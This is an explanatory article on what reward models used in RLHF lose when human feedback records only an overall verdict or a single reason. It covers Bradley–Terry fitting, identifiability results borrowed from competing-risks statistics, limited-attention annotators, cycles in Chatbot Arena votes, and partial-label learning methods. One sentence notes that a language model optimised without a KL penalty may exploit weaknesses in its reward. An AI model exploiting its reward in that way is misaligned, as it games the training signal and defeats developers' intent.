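# What reward models lose when feedback records only one reason

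## What a preference or safety label records, and what it leaves out

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers fit it to human judgments of such outputs, then use its scores to train a second model, usually a language model that answers users' requests. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to produce InstructGPT, and many later recipes are based on that work.

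People who judge an answer weigh whether it is true, whether it could hurt someone, whether it does what the user asked, and how it reads. The dataset seldom records all of these judgments. It may contain only the overall choice, or the choice and one stated reason. What a reward model can learn about the other judgments depends on the label's format and how the label was produced.

### From comparisons to a score

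*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people have written. They then ask annotators which of several answers to the same prompt is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The pipeline relies heavily on comparisons because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

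The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. For two answers A and B, the model sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a one-point lead for the first answer gives about 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives about 95 percent. The difference in rewards equals the log-odds of that preference.

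Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards that make the observed choices likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss for a single comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues split every ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons.

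Once fitted, the reward model becomes the target for the language model, which training pushes to maximize

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that developers add the penalty because the reward is imperfect, and without it the model may find answers that exploit the reward's weaknesses. The penalty limits how much a flawed reward can change the language model, but it doesn't correct the reward.

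### One number for several criteria

The Bradley–Terry model needs one number per answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and rejects the reading that human values are literally a single quantity. Several different reasons can go into that number. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, an annotator should mark one answer "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, if only one of the two follows all the instructions, or if they differ greatly in readability and formatting. The mark itself doesn't record which of these reasons applied.

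The mixture of criteria behind a label can also change while the label format stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A pair containing one helpful but dangerous answer could therefore receive opposite labels in the two phases without any disagreement among the labelers. The evaluation also included eleven yes/no items on each answer, including whether it contained hallucinations, gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. The reward model's loss used only the rankings and had no term for such items.

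Recent datasets often follow the same pattern. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants rated their overall preference between two answers on a five-point scale and could add a note. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again and favoured the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Near-ties and inattention probably explain some of the inconsistency, but people may also have weighed the criteria differently the second time. A Bradley–Terry model treats all of this inconsistency as noise around a fixed difference in reward.

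### Notation and a running example

Suppose there are K criteria. Let zₖ equal 1 if a response fails criterion k and 0 if it passes, and let z be the list of all K values. The verdict v depends on the whole list. In a safety review, v is "accept" or "reject"; in a comparison, it depends on two lists, one for each answer. The recorded reason m is the single criterion stored with the verdict. The recording rule q(m | z) gives the probability that m is recorded when the true failures are z. The rule may come from a fixed policy, a reviewer's habit or a mixture of the two.

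In the running example, an annotator rejects any response that is harmful (H), false (F), or both. A response that tells a parent to give a feverish toddler adult aspirin, and adds that aspirin is an antibiotic, is both. Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 600 are fine, 150 are only harmful, 150 are only false, and 100 are both. If the log stores only the most severe reason for each rejection, and harm ranks above falsehood, it will contain 600 acceptances, 250 rejections for harm, and 150 for falsehood, although 250 responses were false. The 100 responses with both faults cannot be distinguished in the log from those that were only harmful.

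When the labeling rule gives harm precedence over falsehood, a record of "false" implies that the response was not harmful. An analyst has to know the rule to draw this inference, because the log alone doesn't show whether a false response was also harmful.

### Five formats and their formal models

Two criteria are too few to tell all the common formats apart, so the table adds rudeness and irrelevance. Each row shows a possible entry for the same response, which is harmful and false but not rude or irrelevant. The annotator rejected it mainly for the harm.

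| Feedback format | Possible entry | Formal model | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Reject | Hidden criteria | Which criteria failed, and how many |
| One recorded reason | Reject: harmful | Single positive label | Whether anything else failed too |
| Shortlist with one decisive reason | Reject: harm or falsehood | Partial label | Which listed reason was decisive |
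| "Not because of k" | Reject: not for rudeness | Complementary label | Which of the other reasons was decisive |
| Every criterion judged | Reject: harmful yes, false yes, rude no, irrelevant no | Full labels | How much each failure counted in the verdict |

The first four formats lose different information, so a remedy for one may not help with another. When the data contain only a verdict, the learner gets an average over whatever criteria the annotators used. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduces the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is absent from the data. One of its examples is a dataset that combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness, without labeling which are which.

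A recorded reason removes part of that uncertainty. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, define the setting for images, where each picture has one label known to be true and every other label could be true or false. They point out that single positives do not directly show which classes tend to occur together, as two or more positive labels per image would. In the running example, the records leave out the overlap between H and F. Assume-negative training, a common shortcut, treats every unrecorded reason as absent, which is wrong for all 100 responses with both faults.

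With partial labels, by contrast, the annotator supplies a set of candidates, exactly one of which is correct. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) also requires that the set be neither empty nor the full list, since the full list would carry no information. A response that is both harmful and false fits this definition only if the correct label is the decisive reason for the verdict. If the labels are faults in the response, "harmful" and "false" are both correct, but the definition allows only one correct candidate.

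*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed labels that name a class an example does not belong to, because ruling out one class takes less effort than finding the right one in a long list. A complementary label is the extreme case of a partial label, with every class but one still a candidate. It narrows a long list very little. With four criteria, "not for rudeness" leaves three possible reasons, and with twenty it would leave nineteen. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) presents learning from partial and complementary labels as problems with a single true class per example, while *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats the versions in which several labels can be true together. In the single-class version, "not for rudeness" means only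 that rudeness was not the deciding reason, so the response may well be rude, whereas in the multi-label version it means the response is not rude.

Labels like those in the last row also exist in practice. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as judges, has annotators compare two responses separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and write two or three sentences of explanation for each. Even labels this complete don't explicitly record how annotators weighed the criteria against each other, so an analyst has to infer this by comparing the overall choices with the separate ones.

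### Recording rules in practice

Recording only one reason when several apply is an established practice in content moderation. Meta's *Content actioned*, a page updated in November 2024, explains that reviewers first decide whether content breaks the rules and, if it does, then choose a violation type. When content breaks several standards, Meta attributes the action to one primary violation. This is typically the violation of the most severe standard, but in other cases the reviewer decides which reason was the main one. The page describes how Meta counts enforcement and does not cover how any reward model is trained. Anyone who reused such logs as training data, however, would be using labels recorded under this rule.

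YouTube has a similar policy for videos. Reviewers record the most severe violation as the reason for removal, and if there are several severe violations, they pick the one that is most obvious or most indicative of the uploader's intent. Before 2017, Meta did not require reviewers to label the violation and relied on what users had entered in their reports, and YouTube's reviewers at first logged only the action taken. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which specifies how online platforms submit moderation decisions to a public database, requires one category for each decision and lets platforms add more for any other reasons.

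Under a strict severity ranking, q(m | z) is a known function, because the true failures determine the stored reason. The discretionary part of these policies is harder to write down, because which violation a reviewer finds "most obvious" depends on the particular video as well as on the rules it breaks. The rule therefore becomes q(m | z, x, y). *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning*, like much work on noisy labels, assumes that once the true label is given, the recorded set does not depend on the example.

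### Identifiable and consistent

A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited supply of the kind of data collected would determine it. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in exactly 75 percent of an unlimited number of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward must then be log 3, or about 1.1, so the difference is identifiable. The individual rewards are not, because 1.1 and 0 fit the data as well as 101.1 and 100. This ambiguity is harmless in RLHF, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change any ranking. When a label records only "reject", the split between harmful and false responses can also be unidentifiable, and that may matter a great deal.

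A training method is consistent if its result approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows. Suppose 20 percent of responses are false, but a logging fault deletes a random half of the "false" tags. Estimating the rate from the remaining tags is inconsistent, because the estimate approaches 10 percent. Doubling the count fixes this and makes the method consistent, but only if we know what share of the tags the fault deletes. If it deletes 70 percent of them, the doubled estimate approaches 12 percent, and more data makes it look more precise without correcting the error.

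*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* distinguishes two kinds of consistency. A method is classifier-consistent if, with infinite data, it finds the best classifier available. It is risk-consistent if it can also estimate any given classifier's true average loss from the imperfect labels. Risk-consistency implies classifier-consistency, but not the reverse. In general, a method can achieve neither for a quantity that the data do not identify.

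### Four views of the missing criteria

Researchers who work on this problem start from different rows of the table, and that accounts for some of the disagreement among them.

One view is that the missing criteria cannot be recovered, because different combinations of hidden judgments produce exactly the same verdicts. *Distributional Preference Learning* supplies much of the reasoning for this view. Work on weakly supervised learning, which deals with incomplete or ambiguous labels, supports the opposite view, that training can correct for the omission when the rule for what gets recorded is known or simple enough to assume. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) states the optimistic version in its title. A third view is that overall preferences already contain the criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) support this by fitting weights for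 dozens of separately scored behaviours to overall rankings, though they also complain that aggregate judgments obscure what drives the reward. The remaining view is that annotators must be asked for more. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and state a preference on each.

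## The view that the missing criteria cannot be recovered from the labels

Two very different sets of responses can produce identical records. Under the rule from the running example, which ranks harm above falsehood, the faults of 100 rejected responses could divide in either of these ways.

| Among 100 rejected responses | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 30 | 70 |
| False only | 30 | 30 |
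| Both | 40 | 0 |
| Log entries for harm | 70 | 70 |
| Log entries for falsehood | 30 | 30 |
| Responses that were in fact false | 70 | 30 |

Both logs contain 70 entries for harm and 30 for falsehood, so an analyst could not tell the two worlds apart, even with more records collected under the same rule.

Many other divisions also fit the log. If b percent of the rejected responses are both harmful and false, then 70 − b percent are only harmful and 30 + b percent are false in total. Since b can be anything from 0 to 70, the true share of false responses could be anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. An analyst who knows the recording rule exactly can work out from the log the share of harmful responses (70 percent) and the share that were false but harmless (30 percent), but not the share that were both.

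Whether this matters depends on the developer's goal. A reward model that only has to copy the verdicts loses nothing, since reviewers reject all 100 responses in both worlds. But if the developer removed the harmful material from every response and changed nothing else, 70 responses would still deserve rejection in world 1 and 30 in world 2, and the developer couldn't tell from the log which number to expect.

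One objection is that a reward model is also trained on the text of each response. It could learn signs of falsehood from the 30 responses logged as false, then check the other 70 for them. This may work well, but it assumes that false claims look alike in harmful and harmless responses. Researchers can't test that assumption with the log, because it never records falsehood in a harmful response. False claims about drug doses probably appear in harmful answers more often than false claims about film history do, so a model trained on the harmless cases could miss false claims about doses.

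### The same problem in survival statistics

Statisticians studied this problem, which they call competing risks, long before reward models existed. A person can die or a machine can break down from any of several causes, but researchers see only the one that happens first. When a patient dies of heart disease, researchers can't observe when cancer would have killed them.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, gives each cause of death a potential survival time, the age at which an individual would die if that cause were the only one. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. They often want to predict mortality after medicine eliminates one of the causes, which is like asking how many responses would still fail once the harm is gone.

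Tsiatis proved that the observed ages and causes of death do not identify the joint distribution of the potential survival times. A model with fully independent causes can reproduce any such data exactly. In this model, the death rate each cause would have by itself at a given age equals the rate at which it kills the survivors at that age in the data. A researcher who assumes independence therefore always gets a perfect fit, even if the causes are closely related, so the fit is no evidence for the assumption.

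The error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the probability of escaping the first cause until age s and the second until age t is

exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − 0.02st).

The last term makes the two causes dependent. If only the first cause were present, 37 percent of individuals would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units). Even with unlimited, error-free data, an analyst who assumed independence would calculate exp(−0.1 × 10 − 0.01 × 10²), or about 14 percent.

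Even without assumptions about dependence, the data give bounds. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, illustrate them with ten machines. By time 5, three had failed from the cause of interest and four had stopped for some other reason. Without the other reason, at least three of the ten would have failed by then, the number logged for the cause, and at most seven, the total number that stopped. The range of 30 to 100 percent for false responses comes from the same calculation, using the entries for falsehood and the total number of rejections.

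Bedford and Meilijson also warn that the usual assumption of independence can make a component look too reliable. In one example with exponentially distributed lifetimes, assuming independence yields the lowest failure rate that the data allow. A safety team would make a similar mistake if it treated the 30 percent in its log as the actual share of false responses, since 30 percent is the lowest share the records allow.

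### Assumptions that restore identification

Researchers have since found many assumptions that make the competing-risks model identifiable, and Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2012) review a number of them in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*. One is that the causes are independent. Another is that the copula is known. A copula is a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other, separately from how each behaves on its own. Schwarz and colleagues consider a known copula about as unrealistic as independence. They also cite what the statistician Martin Crowder called an "identifiability crisis". He showed in 1991 that the joint distribution stays unidentifiable even if researchers know the separate distribution of each potential survival time.

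A weaker assumption is that the copula belongs to a particular family with one unknown parameter. Schwarz and colleagues prove that, for many common families, this is enough to identify the copula when the separate distributions are known. Assuming only that the copula is symmetric isn't enough, because two symmetric copulas can differ in regions the data don't cover.

Other assumptions use additional variables. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which such variables overturn the negative result in two standard classes of survival model. *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions* (2023) relies on variables that affect one cause but not the other. In content review, the obscurity of a question might play this role if it made false answers more common but not harmful ones. This is doubtful, since an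 obscure question about medication could make both more common.

These assumptions are often impossible to check. In *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) describe the bounds without any restriction as wide and uninformative, and call any restriction that narrows them "non-testable". Their theorem shows that if two variables affect only the first cause, the data identify the ratio of their effects on it, even though the dependence between the causes and the separate distributions remain unknown.

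Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, shows that "non-testable" is too strong as a general rule. The setting has two yes/no variables, each affecting only one cause, and a copula from a specified family. The variables divide the population into four groups, whose survival rates must satisfy an equation if the assumptions hold. If no value of the copula's parameter satisfies this equation, at least one assumption is false. The test doesn't show which one, and passing it does not prove the assumptions true. A safety team that relied on similar assumptions could sometimes learn that they were wrong, but would still need another reason to believe them.

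### Choices that hide the state of opinion

Comparisons usually come without a reason. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what can be learned when anonymous annotators must choose one of two answers. If the choices split 50–50, every annotator may be wavering between the two answers. Alternatively, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, perhaps because they rank the criteria differently. It is also possible that all of them find the answers equal or impossible to compare, and pick at random because the form has no other option.

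All three situations produce the same data, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that only the average direction of preference is identifiable. If 70 percent choose answer A, the share of annotators without a real preference could be anything from zero to 60 percent. Asking the same person the same question twice would show how much of the disagreement is stable, and an option to abstain would show how many people have no preference. The analyst needs both to tell the three situations apart.

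*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) finds that pairwise choices also fail to determine how people's tastes are correlated, for example whether people who like one cautious answer also like another. The paper assumes that people's utilities for a set of answers follow a joint normal distribution. With three or more answers, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise choices. For example, if people like all the answers equally on average, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the correlations are.

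Asking people to pick the best of three answers solves this problem. Suppose A and B are almost interchangeable and C is unrelated to either. C wins about half of the three-way choices, because anyone who prefers C to A also prefers it to B. If all three were unrelated and equally variable, C would win only a third. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify the whole model, so the obstacle in this case is the number of answers people are shown.

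### Comparisons under limited attention

The most developed argument about comparisons comes from Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Annotators have limited time, and they can check fluency, length and format far more cheaply than factual accuracy or long-term consequences. The model describes the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

log-odds = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the true reward difference, the one the annotator would see after taking in all the relevant information. The attention multiplier β is zero or positive. The default η covers influences unrelated to the true reward, such as the order of the answers or an eye-catching layout. Each pair of answers can have its own β and η. The equation is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which information has a cost, and β is the inverse of that cost. Xing says that the theory motivates the equation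 but does not always yield it.

Without a default value for β, which measures how reliably annotators choose the better answer, the same labels can fit very different reward differences. A difference of 0.2 with β = 1 gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a difference of 4 with β = 0.05. In both cases about 55 percent of annotators choose the better answer, and a Bradley–Terry model treats both as near-ties. But in the second case one answer is far better and most annotators fail to notice, which could easily happen when the worse answer is fluent and contains a subtle factual error.

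The model has one multiplier, β, for each comparison and none for individual criteria. If an annotator notices harm but overlooks falsehood, the model can represent this only indirectly, through a low β on pairs that differ mainly in truthfulness.

Low attention does not distort the ranking if it is equally low for every pair. When β is the same for all pairs and every default is zero, the Bradley–Terry rewards are the true rewards multiplied by β, so the order is correct. Attention that differs from pair to pair can distort the ranking.

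**The cycle test.** Xing gives a simple criterion for whether any single score can reproduce a set of choices. Take the log-odds of A over B, of B over C, and of C over A, and add them up. Under the Bradley–Terry model the sum is

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Conversely, if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared answers, a score that reproduces them exists and is unique up to an added constant. If one answer is assigned a score of zero, the score of any other answer is the sum of the log-odds along a path from it to the zero-scored answer. Every such path gives the same total because the cycle sums are zero. Uneven attention generally makes some of the cycle sums nonzero.

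The score can be wrong even when the sum is zero. If annotators like concise answers, and concision adds the same amount to an answer's appeal in every comparison, these amounts cancel around each cycle. The choices therefore pass the test, and the reward model learns the preference for concision as if it were part of the true reward.

When the test fails, developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model, but it may rank answers incorrectly even when the majorities are correct. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

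| Pair | True difference | Attention β | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. The sum around the cycle is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, however, so no score can match all three results. For small ε, and with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to a least-squares compromise. Fixing C at zero and writing a and b for the scores of A and B, the conditions for the best fit are

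2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε.

Their solution is a = 8/3 ε and b = 10/3 ε. The fitted model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and a majority prefers it to B.

The reversal happens because the Bradley–Terry fit has to match the vote totals. With ε = 0.4 and 100 votes on each pair, A collects 60 + 60 = 120 votes and B collects 40 + 88 = 128, so the fit puts B first, as a Borda count would. More votes in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

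The example requires attention to be ten times as high for B and C as for A and C, and Xing doesn't estimate how often such contrasts occur in real annotation. The paper also reanalyses an older experiment on visual judgments, in which sensitivity to the same objective difference varied sixfold between participants. This supports the premise that attention is uneven, but the task was a simple perceptual one and the result doesn't show that reversals are common.

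**Reward, attention and defaults cannot be separated.** A more flexible reward model would not remove the ambiguity. Take any rewards you like and any attention multipliers, and set the default for each pair to

η = observed log-odds − β × (assumed reward difference).

The equation then reproduces every choice probability exactly. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. Someone who insists that B is better by 3 points and that attention is 0.5 can match this figure with a default of 1.9 in A's favour, because 1.9 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.4, and no number of comparisons can refute their account.

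The proof depends on letting the default for each pair take any value. If all defaults are zero, a majority never points in the wrong direction, and only the size of the differences remains unknown. The exception is an exact 50–50 split, which also leaves the direction unknown because attention may have been zero.

**The cost in labels.** Suppose the developer somehow knows β, there is no default, and the only question is which of two answers is better. Low attention still makes the question expensive. If the true difference is δ in one direction or the other, and the developer accepts an error probability of at most 5 percent, Xing's lower bound on the number of labels is

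n ≥ 3.24 / (β² × δ²).

For a difference of 1, the bound is 4 labels when β = 1, 324 when β = 0.1 and 32,400 when β = 0.01. Halving attention quadruples the number of labels required. Votes that split evenly because nobody noticed the difference contain almost no information about which answer is better. They can still look like the most valuable votes to collect, because their outcome is the hardest to predict.

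### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing also looked for cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one. The dataset contains 57,477 comparisons. Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

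The cyclic share, the part of the variation in log-odds that no single score per model can reproduce, was 4.2 percent. Chance alone creates some cycles in a finite sample, so Xing measured this effect by simulating 2,000 datasets from a fitted Bradley–Terry model with the same number of votes per pair. Their average cyclic share was 2.5 percent, and few had a share as high as the observed one (p = 0.008).

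The departure from a single score is small. After a correction for sampling noise, the best single score loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The finding also depends on the treatment of ties, which made up 31 percent of the original comparisons. Counting a tie as half a win for each model raises the p-value to 0.06.

Xing states that the test doesn't establish limited attention as the cause. The votes combine many prompts and many users, which can create cycles even if every user paid full attention and a single score per answer worked perfectly within each prompt. For example, one model might win mainly on coding questions and another on creative writing. The website also chose which pairs of models to compare.

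The results by topic only weakly support the attention explanation. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1 percent against 4.5 percent expected from noise, but the samples were small (p = 0.088). Mathematical prompts had no excess, although checking a calculation also takes effort. The votes are therefore good evidence against one exact score per model, but they provide little information about what annotators overlooked.

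### Several objectives behind one answer

The attention model still assumes a single true reward. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) start from several separate objectives, such as speed and safety in driving, and ask whether comparisons can recover each one. Their annotators have more options than usual. They can prefer either alternative, call the two equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect.

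In their model, the probabilities of these four answers depend on the sum and spread of the utility differences across the objectives. A large sum makes a clear preference more likely. A large spread, measured by the standard deviation, makes "incomparable" more likely because it indicates that the objectives conflict. Two sets of differences with the same sum and spread therefore give the four answers the same probabilities.

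With two objectives, this leaves one basic ambiguity. The two objectives can be identified from the comparisons, but not which is which. An alternative that is 3 points better on harmlessness and 1 point worse on truthfulness has the same sum and spread as one that is 3 points better on truthfulness and 1 point worse on harmlessness. A developer could probably tell the objectives apart by inspecting a few examples.

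The ambiguity is much worse with three or more objectives, because infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well, and most of them are blends of the true ones. For example, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) both add up to 3, and their squares both add up to 9, so they have the same spread. But the first alternative is better on one objective and ties on the others, while the second is better on two and worse on the third. A rotation around the line on which all objectives are equal turns the first set of differences into the second. Applying the same rotation to the differences in every comparison leaves all the answer probabilities unchanged.

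The theorem holds under fairly generous assumptions:

- The developer knows how many objectives there are.
- Each objective is a linear function of features that the developer already knows.
- Annotators follow this particular choice model, including the option "incomparable".
- The comparisons are varied enough. With k features, they must include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, or 55 for ten features.

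The scale of the conflict also cannot be identified from the labels, because strong disagreement between the objectives looks the same in them as mild disagreement judged by a more sensitive annotator.

The comparisons identify the sum of the objectives, so a developer who wants to weight them equally can still find the best behaviour, but one who wants harmlessness to count twice as much as tone needs the separate scores. Ordinary RLHF comparisons contain even less information. Under the same model, a choice between two answers depends only on the sum, so the labels provide no information about the individual objectives.

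Other choice models might let us recover more objectives. Drago and colleagues conjecture that having four possible answers limits how many objectives anyone can satisfactorily recover, but they haven't proved this for choice models in general.

### What the proofs leave unrestricted

Those who think the loss can be corrected reply that all these results treat the recording process as unknown or unrestricted. How people choose does strongly affect what their choices reveal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) studies people who compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour. If people choose according to how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions, unlimited choices identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. Unlimited choices recorded in the same format can fail to do so if people choose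 according to the reward collected during each stretch.

The reply works best against Xing's proof that reward, attention and defaults cannot be separated. That proof allows a different, arbitrary default for every pair, and a developer could rule out some of those defaults, for instance by randomizing the order of the answers.

This argument is less convincing against the other results. The recording rule is fully known in competing risks, where the first failure always determines the record, and in the two-worlds example. Neither case restricts how the causes or faults occur together. Drago and colleagues specify the form of the choice process, and the ambiguity in their model arises because it treats all objectives alike. An analyst who knows how annotators produce labels may therefore still need an assumption about the criteria themselves or a second kind of record.

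Correction under a known recording rule can use such a second record. Suppose another group of reviewers judges similar responses and picks one of the true reasons at random whenever there are two. Harm would make up 50 percent of the reasons in their log in world 1 and 70 percent in world 2. The gap between the two groups' shares of harm is half the overlap, so we can calculate the overlap from the two logs together, but not from either alone. This works only if the second group chooses at random. If those reviewers come to favour the more serious fault, the calculation will understate the overlap, and we won't be able to detect the error from the two logs.

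## The view that the loss can be corrected: partial and complementary labels

The calculation with two logs works because it models how each log arises and then reverses that model. Researchers in weakly supervised learning have built training methods on the same principle. They specify how likely each record is given the truth, and then derive a loss that leads to the right classifier even though the truth never appears in the data.

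Most of these methods assume that every example has exactly one true label. For a rejected output, that label can be the one reason, out of K, that decided the rejection. The classifier has to learn to predict that reason from the output, whether the records are partial labels (shortlists of possible reasons) or complementary labels (reasons ruled out).

### A model of how shortlists arise

To train on shortlists, we need an assumption about how the wrong entries get there. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* makes a very simple one: every shortlist that contains the decisive reason is equally likely, except for the full list, which the model rules out. There are 2^(K−1) − 1 such shortlists, so

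p(shortlist | decisive reason) = 1 / (2^(K−1) − 1)

if the shortlist contains the decisive reason, and zero otherwise. With four reasons, harm can appear on seven shortlists: alone, with one of the three other reasons, or with two of them. Each has a probability of 1/7.

People are unlikely to write shortlists this way on their own, but a developer can have software draw a random set of reasons and ask the annotator whether the decisive one is among them. The answer is "yes" half the time, and the paper proves that those sets follow the uniform model exactly. A "no" is just as useful, because the decisive reason must then be one of those left out.

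### Two losses for shortlists

The paper derives two losses from this model, one risk-consistent and the other classifier-consistent.

The risk-consistent loss divides the blame for an error among the candidates according to how probable each one is. If pᵢ is the probability that reason i was decisive, its weight is

wᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over the shortlist).

Suppose a classifier gives harm, falsehood and rudeness probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the annotator's shortlist is "harm or rudeness". Excluding falsehood leaves a total of 0.7, so harm gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and rudeness gets 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.143. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to a label. The loss is 0.51 for harm and 2.30 for rudeness, and the weighted total is 0.77.

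Averaged over the shortlists, this weighted loss equals the loss that the developer would have measured with the true labels. (The paper's formula includes a factor of one half because it sums over all K reasons, not just the candidates.) The weights require the true probabilities, which are unknown, so in practice the algorithm uses the classifier's own predictions instead. As a result, the classifier's current predictions affect what it learns next.

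The classifier-consistent loss treats the whole shortlist as the thing to predict. Write gᵢ for the classifier's predicted probability of reason i. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, the loss is

−log(sum of gᵢ over the shortlist),

which is −log 0.7 = 0.36 in the example. This loss never asks which candidate is right and only penalizes probability placed outside the shortlist. The classifier can still learn the answer by combining examples. If some outputs of a certain kind have the shortlist "harm or rudeness" and others have "harm or irrelevance", harm is the only reason that fits all of them.

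With cross-entropy, the two losses update the classifier in the same direction if the weights come from its current predictions. The paper's algorithm takes the weights from the previous pass through the data, so the results differ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the risk-consistent method classified 77.9 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 75.8 percent for the classifier-consistent method. With simple linear models, the two methods performed about equally well.

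Training on shortlists reduces accuracy surprisingly little when the shortlists match the model. With ten classes, the average shortlist contains about five and a half labels. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a small neural network trained on such shortlists reached 94.0 percent accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent when trained on the true labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, the figures were 89.5 and 89.9 percent.

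Accuracy drops more when the shortlists don't match. In the most uneven case tested, the risk-consistent method's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell to 81.6 percent. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, its accuracy fell from 78.5 to 68.2 percent, and the classifier-consistent method's fell from 75.7 to 56.1 percent. The paper recommends measuring the entropy of the shortlists before training, since higher entropy indicates a better match. There is some evidence that the methods tolerate a mismatch, since at least one of the two outperformed all six older methods on four of five datasets with naturally occurring shortlists.

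### Progressive identification

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, arrive at almost the same algorithm from a different starting point. Since only one candidate label is true, they want the classifier to fit only the candidate with the lowest loss, which is its best guess. If this rule is applied literally and the best guess is wrong early on, all further training on that example reinforces the mistake.

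Progressive identification makes the choice gradually. All candidates on a shortlist start with equal weights, so if there are three, each gets one third. After every small batch of examples, the algorithm updates the classifier and recalculates the weights from its latest predictions, using the formula for wᵢ. A candidate to which the classifier gives a higher probability gets more weight in the next round, and the true label usually ends up with the most weight.

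This works because neural networks tend to learn frequent patterns first. If every shortlist for a certain kind of output includes harm while the other candidates vary, harm is the most frequent candidate, so the network tends to learn it first.

Progressive identification works better when it updates the weights often. In one test on a small dataset of synthetic control charts, each wrong label had a 70 percent chance of being included in the shortlist. The method reached 95 percent accuracy, while a variant that updated the weights only every 100 passes through the data reached 48 percent.

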